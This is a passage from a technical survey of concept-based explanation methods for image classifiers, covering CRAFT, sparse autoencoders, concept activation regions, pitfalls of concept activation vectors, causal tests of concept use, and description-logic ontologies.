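where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. The method needs activations that are never negative, which many networks guarantee by replacing negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the factorisation finds the vectors (2, 0, 1), which turns out to stand for stripes, and (0, 1, 1), which stands for grass. A crop with the activation (4, 1, 3) is two parts stripes and one part grass, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3). Because the vectors can only be added, never subtracted, they tend to correspond to parts of what the images show. To analyse a new image, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the image's activation.

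Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that K-means minimises the same error as NMF under a different constraint. So does principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. They compared the three on ten classes, with these results for the network ResNet50:

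| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Change between subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each crop has one concept, in the amount 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | No negative entries | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| PCA | Perpendicular concept vectors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

PCA reproduces the activations best, but every crop contains some of every concept, and the concepts change considerably when the images do. It can also miss a feature that all images of a class share, such as the stripes in a set of zebra pictures, because it causes no variation. NMF is a compromise between the other two.

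CRAFT's second step splits up concepts that are hard to interpret. Towards the end of a network, the activations of a class's images become more alike, so several concepts can merge into one. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which such a concept is most present and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues showed volunteers a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or the new subgroup. The volunteers chose the subgroup about three times out of four. The subgroups also made it slightly easier to find an odd one out, but the gain was statistically significant only for people without expertise in machine learning.

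To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and passes it through the rest of the network. If M stands for the random multipliers and Y for the resulting class score, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A concept's Sobol index is the share of the variation in the class score that would remain, on average, if every other concept stayed fixed. Unlike the TCAV score, it accounts for magnitudes and covers large changes, up to the complete removal of a concept. Removing the concepts with the highest Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing those with the highest TCAV scores.

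Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a network will do with new images. They divided the accuracy of people who had studied explanations by that of people who had seen none. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, the ratio was 1.53 with CRAFT, 1.15 with ACE and 1.34 with the best heat map. For a classifier of leaves, the ratio was only slightly higher with CRAFT (1.15) than with the best heat map (1.13). For a classifier of two fox species, people did worse with CRAFT (0.87) or ACE (0.78) than with no explanation.

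### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a small number of concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns hundreds or thousands of them for all images at once. Researchers first developed the technique for language models and have since applied it to image networks. In the form given by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, it turns an activation z into a list of features u and then tries to rebuild z from them:

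u = σ(W(z − b)), ẑ = Vu + b

Here σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero, and training chooses W, V and b. The basic version minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σⱼ |uⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the K largest features for each image. The features usually outnumber the units in the layer, consistent with the idea of superposition.

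In the basic version, feature j is active when wⱼ·(z − b) > 0, where wⱼ is the j-th row of W. This condition defines a flat boundary, like that of the linear classifier behind a CAV. Training places the boundary wherever it helps to rebuild activations from few features, without using labelled pictures.

Such features do not necessarily match human concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list the usual structural goals: many features, few of them active at once, and nearly perpendicular vectors. They argue that meeting these goals may be necessary for interpretable features but does not guarantee them.

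Klotz and colleagues tested how well autoencoder features match labelled attributes, such as belly pattern, in bird photographs. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images showing it. Groups of three matched the attributes better than single features did, but all the autoencoders did much worse than linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the attribute labels. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes that the features did not isolate.

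One cause is feature splitting, in which several features share what people regard as one concept. For example, Klotz and colleagues suggest that "striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Their matching procedure counts an attribute as present if at least one feature in the group is active. This works if one feature covers broad stripes and another narrow ones, but not for their own example, because the belly feature alone would make a bird with a plain belly count as having a striped one.

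Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird at a time, for example from a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on. For the variant that keeps only the K largest feature activations, larger autoencoders matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these changes. Some of their features probably detected things that appear alongside an attribute rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

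Features can also violate the relation between a general concept and a specific one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) require the general feature "tennis" to be active whenever a specific feature such as "tennis racket" is, and measure how often this holds. In autoencoders trained on visual data, they found that feature absorption systematically undermined the hierarchy. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on images that a more specific one already covers. The training objective encourages this because it penalizes one active feature less than two. A feature for stripes could thus respond to tigers and shirts but not to zebras, because a zebra feature already covers them.

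### Regions with curved boundaries

CAVs and the features of a basic sparse autoencoder both rely on flat boundaries. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why a flat boundary may not be enough, using the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network's last layer before the class scores has to make the four classes linearly separable, but training doesn't require it to make striped animals linearly separable from unstriped ones.

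Suppose this layer has two units and places tigers at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0), cows at (0, 1) and zebras at (0, 0). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, because each class sits at a corner of a square. But no line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. A rule of the form "striped if w·z + b > 0" would have to give positive values for tigers and zebras, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and values of zero or less for lions and cows, which add up to the same expression, so no such rule exists. The difference of means also fails, because the striped and unstriped animals both average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is zero and gives no direction.

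Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region (CAR), a part of the activation space in which the concept is mostly present. They measure how close two activations are with a kernel, a function such as

κ(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z − z′‖²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. The concept density at a point z is

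ρ(z) = mean of κ(z, h(x)) over positive images − mean of κ(z, h(x)) over negative images

With γ = 2, the density in the example is 0.37 at the tigers and zebras and −0.37 at the lions and cows. It is positive in two opposite quarters of the plane, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

Computing the density requires a comparison with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector machine with the same kernel to draw the boundary. It assigns to each point the value

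s(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ κ(z, h(xᵢ)) + b

where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Training chooses b and the weights αᵢ, many of which are zero, so only some of the examples count. The region consists of all points with s(z) > 0. Its boundary can curve, and the region can have several separate parts.

They tested these classifiers on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries classified new examples substantially more accurately than flat ones, especially in late layers. Early layers often have far more units than examples, which makes it easy to find a flat boundary that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

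Crabbé and van der Schaar's TCAR score for a class is the share of its images whose activations lie inside the concept's region. They use this score because a region has no single direction to move along. For birds, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of images that show the concept according to human labels, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. TCAV also mistakenly linked yellow wings to American crows.

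This comparison favours TCAR, since the TCAR score is by definition an estimate of how many images show the concept. The score does not involve the part of the network that computes the class scores, so if a layer recorded stripes perfectly and the rest of the network did not use them, the TCAR score of "striped" for zebras would still be close to 1. The score therefore does not test whether the networks use the concepts, although Crabbé and van der Schaar could reasonably expect them to, having chosen concepts that are clearly tied to the classes.

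Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues make a broader case against representing a concept as a single vector. They cite research on large object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. In these networks, the activations for a concept spread over the space with varying density, overlap with those of other concepts, and break up into distinct sub-concepts. A single vector doesn't capture any of this, or how abruptly a concept sets in. For example, one would expect a sudden change between intact and broken glasses, but a gradual one between a neutral face and a smile.

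This combines two objections. *Concept Boundary Vectors* lists two separate assumptions, that a flat boundary can separate a concept and that the concept is homogeneous, meaning that one vector can capture most of it. Overlap can violate the first assumption, and a split into sub-concepts can violate the second even where a flat boundary exists. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues recommend regions or probability distributions instead, but note that regions of arbitrary shape are unsuitable for logical reasoning. They suggest cones, for which "and", "or" and "not" have natural geometric counterparts.

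### Names before and after discovery

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders produce unnamed vectors and sets of images. An image belongs to a concept if it is near a cluster's centre, contains a large enough amount of the concept, or falls within a learned boundary. A person then looks at the clearest examples and names the concept. With a CAR, a person chooses the name and the probe set first, but a learned boundary still determines whether each new image belongs to the concept.

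People do not always give a cluster the same name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked thirty participants to describe clusters in one word each, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Either name may fit the segments they saw, but only "human" or "person" would also cover a picture of a hand.

The name given to a concept can also affect how an error is explained. One network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Fel, Picard and colleagues named the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", since people in shovel pictures often wear ski pants to clear snow. "Bulky trousers" might have described the second concept equally well, and would make the error look less strange.

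Researchers have begun to use language models to name concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and asks a multimodal model to summarise what the top-scoring images for each feature have in common. Chiaburu and colleagues also test the names. A language model reads captions of small image patches, along with how strongly each patch activates a feature, and proposes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on patches from other images, half of which are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a name that fits only a few striking examples should score badly. This score did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability for sparse autoencoders, which did not correlate with one another either.

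*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) is fully automatic and reverses the order by starting with words. The language model GPT-4o lists typical attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A second model, GroundedSAM, then searches the class's pictures for each attribute and marks the matching segment. ConEx drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the pictures or cover too little of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

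For each concept, ConEx then computes a CAV as the difference between the mean activations of 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The result is a relative vector, which separates a yellow beak, for example, from concepts such as other bird parts instead of from random photographs. In convolutional networks, the method masks the surroundings of a segment at every layer instead of filling them with a uniform colour. The only part it fills in is a narrow border around the segment, at the first layer, using the average of the nearest unmasked pixels. ConEx combines the vectors with a heat map to show where each concept appears and how much it contributes to the class score.

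Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching explanation from five. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. ConEx also did better when the researchers revealed or masked an image's concepts step by step and recorded the effect on the network's output.

Methods that start with words can miss concepts the network uses. Their vectors come from the network's activations, but their candidate concepts come from a language model's list of what is typical of a class. If a network recognises malignant skin lesions by the ink marks around them, such a list could easily omit the ink. ACE and CRAFT could in principle find it without anyone suspecting it beforehand, but someone would then have to recognise it as ink.

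## What a concept vector measures besides its label

A concept activation vector is named after the pictures an analyst collects, so striped pictures produce a vector called "striped" regardless of what the linear classifier learned from them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out that researchers scrutinise vectors found by clustering but rarely question vectors that come with a label. The usual check is the classifier's accuracy on new images, which is weak evidence that the vector matches its label.

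Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 148 kinds of object, such as "horse", on the activations of the network ResNet50. They then ran each classifier on more images without the object and trained a second classifier, using 50 of the first one's false positives as its positive examples. The second "horse" classifier therefore had no horses in its training images. On average, the second classifiers still recognised the objects in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first ones. The two classifiers' vectors for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the first classifier's errors were used to train the second.

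Another of their tests, which avoids this problem, replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, so that a horse might no longer stand on grass. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The altered pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the fall, but the classifiers evidently relied heavily on the surroundings. Vectors computed as a difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues recommend for TCAV, did no better, at 54%. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, their average still contains almost all of the pasture.

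One remedy is to use segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained vectors to respond only at the marked positions. These vectors were 59% accurate on images with random backgrounds, but only 63% accurate on ordinary images. They also tended to respond more strongly to textures, such as shiny metal for "car", than to parts such as wheels. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy on changed backgrounds alongside ordinary accuracy.

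### Red triangles

A vector may also respond to a second concept that has a label of its own. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. The vector v_c for a concept c is entangled with a concept d if

z⁺ · v_c > z⁻ · v_c for every z⁺ in A_d⁺ and every z⁻ in A_d⁻

where A_d⁺ and A_d⁻ are the activations of the positive and negative images for d. In other words, the vector for c ranks every picture of d above every picture without it. Real vectors rarely meet such a strict condition, so in practice Nicolson and colleagues mostly look at the cosine similarity between the vectors for c and d.

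To study the effects, they needed images in which they controlled how concepts go together. They wrote a generator called Elements, which places four small shapes on each image and varies their colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to every class of which it contains an example. A network cannot detect a striped triangle just by finding stripes somewhere and a triangle somewhere else. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on each of three versions, which tie red and triangle together more and more closely:

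| Version | Allowed combinations | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | Any colour with any shape | No positive association |
| E₂ | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| E₃ | All red elements are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the network trained on E₁, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on E₂, "red" also had high scores. Yet of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and this network classified all of them correctly. Since triangles in E₂ can also be green or blue, it did not need red to recognise them.

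The high score comes from the probe set. A positive image for "red" contains four red elements, whose other properties follow the dataset's rules. In E₂ these elements must all be triangles, while the negative images show a mixture of shapes. The linear classifier can therefore use both redness and triangularity to separate the two sets. Suppose unit 1 of a layer responds to redness, unit 2 responds to triangularity, and the "red" vector is (0.8, 0.6). If the logit for "striped triangles" depends on unit 2 and ignores unit 1, its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "red" is 0.6. Even if redness lowered the logit, with a gradient of (−0.5, 1), the sensitivity would be −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 for every image, and "red" would get a perfect TCAV score.

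The network's perfect accuracy shows only that red is unnecessary, though Nicolson and colleagues conclude from it that the network probably doesn't use red. In E₂ a striped red element is always a striped triangle, so a network could treat redness as extra evidence without making a mistake. A striped red square, which the training images never contained, would be a better test. If it raised the logit for "striped triangles" more than a striped blue square did, the network would be using colour.

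Entanglement can also be negative. An element has only one colour, and the "red" vector pointed partly away from "green" and "blue", so it represented "red, not green and not blue". The effect was weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours. The associations are less tidy in photographs. For a network trained on ImageNet, the vectors closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was close because many of the hedge pictures include a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues advise analysts to compare the vectors of related concepts and check whether the similarities make sense before interpreting a high TCAV score.

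Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove the overlap. They worked with photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. The two vectors were similar, and adding the "necktie" vector to a face in an image generator could also add a moustache. Their method trains the vectors for all the concepts together and minimises

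L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the usual objective for fitting the vectors to the labelled images. C is a matrix with one vector per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between all pairs of vectors. I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term penalises any similarity between different vectors. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and if it is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts. An analyst can also penalise chosen pairs more heavily. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perpendicular and still separated positive from negative images nearly as well as before.

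The method needs some pictures that show one concept without the other, such as men with beards and no neckties. In E₃, every picture of a red element is also a picture of a triangle. The penalty could still make the two vectors perpendicular, but nothing in the examples would determine which vector should represent red.

### Position in the image

When an analyst flattens a layer's grid of activations into one list, the linear classifier learns a separate weight for every channel at every position. A vector learned from stripes on the left of the image may therefore hardly respond to stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v_c spatially dependent with respect to two locations, μ₁ and μ₂, if

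z · v_c > z′ · v_c for every z in A_c,μ₁ and every z′ in A_c,μ₂

where the two sets contain the activations of images that show the concept at μ₁ and at μ₂. This is possible only if the layer's activations carry information about location, as they usually do in convolutional networks.

To make the dependence visible, they put the vector back into the shape of the grid and calculate the norm of the weights at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Where this norm is close to zero, that part of the image contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. When stripes could appear anywhere in the example images, the norms averaged over 30 vectors were even across the grid, although individual vectors had uneven patterns that cancelled out. When the stripes appeared only on the left, the weights were concentrated there.

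Spatial dependence can be useful if the analyst creates it on purpose. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on position-based classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from random vectors, so the network's sensitivity to stripes depended on their position. But an analyst whose example pictures all show the concept in the centre would get a position-dependent vector by accident. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the spatial norms to detect this.

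Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues prevent it by giving each channel the same weight at every position, which is equivalent to summing the channel's activations over the whole grid before training. This suits convolutional networks, which respond similarly to a feature wherever it appears. Without this constraint, vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, probably because these show whether there is sky. The constraint greatly reduced this reliance. But accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 55% to 57%, so most of the dependence on surroundings remained. The constraint would also be unsuitable for concepts defined by their position.

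### One concept in several layers

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and vectors with the same label can have different effects in different layers. Let q be the part of the network that turns the activation z of an earlier layer into the activation of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors v₁ and v₂ from these layers consistent if, for every image,

q(z + v₁) = q(z) + v₂

Adding v₁ in the earlier layer then has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding v₂ in the later one. They prove that this is possible only if q is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁ (which may be constant). Neural networks are unlikely to have this form, since many replace negative numbers with zero. For a single unit that does this, with v₁ = 1, raising the input from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0,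 so no single v₂ fits both cases.

They also looked for vectors that were consistent across layers in trained networks. Starting with a "striped" vector in one layer, they adjusted a vector in a later layer to match its effect as closely as possible, but an error always remained. Ordinary "striped" vectors from the two layers matched less well than the adjusted pair, but better than random vectors.

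This definition is so strict that failing it says little about TCAV, which counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often the TCAV scores themselves disagree, using a layer consistency score:

|2(p − 0.5)|

Here p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average score of random vectors. The result is 1 if the concept's score is on the same side of that average in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly divided. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

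| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a concept and a class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Share of pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Results from different layers usually agree, but for about one concept-class pair in seven on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers contradict the rest. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, even though the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. On ImageNet, results from a late layer suggested that stripes support the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while results from earlier layers suggested that stripes make no difference.

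Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors from different layers capture different components of a concept. They generated images to match the "car" vector at successive layers. The images showed box-like shapes for the earlier layers and whole sections of cars for the later ones. They recommend computing vectors in several layers, but there is no rule for deciding which layer is right if the results conflict. Accuracy is a poor guide. It generally rises towards the end of a network, yet Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which the "dog" vector had no special effect on dog breeds.

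### The choice of negative images

Nicolson and colleagues applied all these checks to a medical case, modelled on an earlier study that used concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and computed vectors for 12 clinical concepts, such as "irregular streaks", from images that experts had labelled. They also added rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible confounders. A confounder is a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training images without being a sign of the disease. For example, Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers specific to each hospital.

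With random skin images as the negative set, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues then used images in which the experts had labelled the concept "absent", which raised accuracy to 60–75%. The classifiers for the confounders reached 80–90%, perhaps because confounders are visually simpler.

The TCAV scores for the clinical concepts looked convincing because they were often consistent across layers, and irregular or atypical structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Changing the negative images made little difference to the scores. But when the negatives were "absent" images, vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with all the others.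 This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

A small example shows how the negative images can have this effect. Suppose unit 1 of a layer registers visible blood vessels and unit 2 registers how irregular they are. The average activation is (0, 0) for images without vessels, (1, −0.5) for regular vessels and (1, 0.5) for irregular ones. The table gives the difference of means for two choices of negatives, before scaling:

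| Negative images | Average of the negatives | "Regular" vector | "Irregular" vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vessels | (0, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 |
| Equal mix of regular and irregular vessels | (1, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −1 |

The positive images are the same in both rows. In the first row, the two vectors mainly measure whether vessels are visible, so both "regular" and "irregular" would get high TCAV scores if the melanoma logit rose whenever vessels were visible, whatever their form. In the second row, the vectors measure only the form of the vessels.

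Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. Random negatives led to poor accuracy, and "absent" negatives led to vectors that did not represent their labels. Checking consistency across layers had not revealed the problem, which is a strong argument for comparing opposite concepts.

The vectors for the confounders were more trustworthy. In early layers, the weights for "dark corners" were concentrated in the corners, as they should be. Those for "dark borders" were concentrated at the top, which suggested that most of the example images had their border there. Flipping the images at random improved the accuracy but barely changed the spatial norms. The evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners was still weak, and the results for rulers were contradictory. A ruler appeared to make melanoma more likely in one layer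 and less likely in another, although the two layers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

### The choice of image collection

Replacing the whole probe set can change a vector almost completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They computed vectors for 32 concepts twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well in images from their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Linear classifiers can give quite different vectors even with images from a single source, so the difference between the collections may not be the only cause.

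Other kinds of explanation also changed with the probe set. One method describes a class by the labelled objects that best predict the network's output. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, which names individual units of the network, gave very different names to 60 of 123 units. It named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the explanations differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few large collections with concept labels exist.

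They also question whether the concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first and infers the room from it, which is implausible if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They compared concepts and classes using normalised average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks the right images first, adjusted for how common the concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For bird attributes and bird species, it was 2.3% and 65.9%. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that one method used to explain it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

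The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because their scores come from linear classifiers on the activations of a network trained for another purpose, while the scene scores come from a network trained on the scenes themselves. A low score may mean that the linear classifier failed to find a concept that the network represents, but a vector from such a classifier would still be a poor basis for an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and fewer than 32 of them. In their user study, people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, but 57% when they had 32.

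### Presence, response and use

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output, and the output can respond to a vector without the network using the concept in its label. These are separate questions, and they need separate tests:

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present in the activations? | Measure a linear classifier's accuracy on new images | Whether the rest of the network depends on it |
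| Does the output respond to the vector? | Compute the TCAV score | Whether the vector stands for the concept alone |
| Does the model use the concept? | Change the concept in the image or the activations and observe the output | Whether the change affected anything else |

For the "red" vector in E₂, the answer to the second question is yes, but the answer to the third may be no.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the information present in a network's activations can differ greatly from the information the network uses. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a white grid. This type of network has one activation for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. They ran it on two images, one with two objects and one with only the first of them, and copied single activations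 from one run into the other. In the middle layers, copying the shared object's activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a linear classifier could not accurately read the count from such activations. In the last layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the objects' activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. The CLS token contained the count from the middle layers on, but copying it changed the answer only in the last layers.

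The pattern held for 20 pairs of images, though only in one network and with very simple pictures. It weakens the argument that a concept must be easy to learn to explain a class, because activations that a linear classifier can barely distinguish may still determine the output.

In language models too, information that can be read from the activations may have little effect on the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks that process nested brackets. A linear classifier could read the nesting depth from their activations, but removing the corresponding directions barely affected performance. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the model Chameleon-7B had readable information in every layer, but interventions were effective only in some of them.

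A more direct test of use is to replace one concept with another inside the model. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with three models that answer questions about images. To turn a concept A, such as red, into a concept B, such as blue, they changed each activation z of the image to

z′ = z − (z · v_A) v_A + (z · v_A) v_B

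This moves the component along v_A to v_B. They tested it on 60 photographs of objects with one main colour and counted how often the model then named the new colour. For example, the model described a red rose as blue.

They compared vectors from trained classifiers with centroid vectors, which point from the average of all activations to the average for one colour. The classifiers recognised colours in new artificial images with an accuracy of at least 99.6%, but their vectors were much worse at changing the answer:

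| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a trained classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The success of the centroid vectors is good evidence that the models use these directions to identify colours. The failure of the classifier vectors shows only that they miss the directions the models use, not that the models ignore colour. However, the two kinds of vector differed in their source images as well as their method of calculation. The classifiers learned from crowded scenes, while the centroids came from images of single shapes.

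A harder test used artificial images and combinations such as "red square". The model had to identify the new object, stop identifying the old one, and still identify a third object that the researchers had not changed. Centroid vectors succeeded in 78.1% of cases with Qwen, 35.9% with InternVL and 75.3% with Gemma, while classifier vectors never exceeded 2%. When the researchers changed only the shape of objects in photographs, the centroids' success rates were just 19.7%, 1.1% and 25.8%, respectively. Savietto and colleagues suggest that shapes in photographs vary too much for vectors learned from perfect squares and stars.

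The example images probably explain why the results for colour were good while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' difference-of-means vectors did badly when the background changed. Savietto and colleagues drew each colour on a plain white background and varied the shape and position, so the average had little besides colour to pick up. Photographs of horses usually include the pasture, so their average can pick up the pasture too.

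## Concepts defined in an ontology

An ontology specifies a term such as "horse" by relating it to other terms, such as "mammal", so it does not depend on photographs. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of which things exist in some part of the world and how they can be related. An ontology gives each term a description for human readers and axioms, which are formal statements that restrict what the term can mean.

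### Individuals, classes and relations

Ontologists usually write axioms in a description logic. Description logics are a family of formal languages, one of which is the basis of the web standard OWL (Web Ontology Language). *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (Lima, Costa and Moreno, 2019) explains that most of these languages have three kinds of name. Individual names stand for particular things, such as a zebra called Zara. Class names, such as Zebra, stand for sets of things. Relation names, such as hasPattern, stand for sets of ordered pairs, and the pair of Zara and her coat pattern would belong to hasPattern. Logicians call classes "concepts" and relations "roles".

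An interpretation I fixes what the names stand for. It consists of a domain Δ, which is the set of all the things under discussion, and a rule that gives each individual name a member of Δ, each class name a subset of Δ, and each relation name a set of pairs. Suppose that Δ has five members: Zara, a horse called Hal, a zebrafish called Dora, Zara's stripe pattern p and Dora's stripe pattern q. An equid is a member of the horse family, so one interpretation is:

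- I(Zebra) = {Zara}
- I(Equid) = I(Mammal) = {Zara, Hal}
- I(Fish) = {Dora}
- I(StripedPattern) = {p, q}
- I(hasPattern) = {(Zara, p), (Dora, q)}

Logical operators combine names into class expressions, which describe further classes. For example, Concept Induction looks for a class expression that covers some examples and excludes others. These are the main operators, with their values in the five-member domain:

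| Operator | Meaning in words | Meaning in sets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has some", ∃r.C | Everything with relation r to at least one C | {x : (x, y) ∈ I(r) for some y ∈ I(C)} | ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern is {Zara, Dora} |
| Conjunction, C ⊓ D | Everything that is both C and D | I(C) ∩ I(D) | Equid ⊓ ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern is {Zara} |
| Negation, ¬C | Everything in the domain that is not C | Δ \ I(C) | ¬Mammal is {Dora, p, q} |

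Another operator, ∀r.C, means "has relation r only to members of C". Even something with no relation r to anything qualifies, so the class ∀hasPattern.StripedPattern includes Hal, who has no pattern.

A class expression is neither true nor false. Axioms are, and Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, list the conditions under which an interpretation makes each kind true:

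| Axiom | Meaning in words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass, C ⊑ D | Every C is a D | I(C) ⊆ I(D) |
| Equivalence, C ≡ D | C and D have exactly the same members | I(C) = I(D) |
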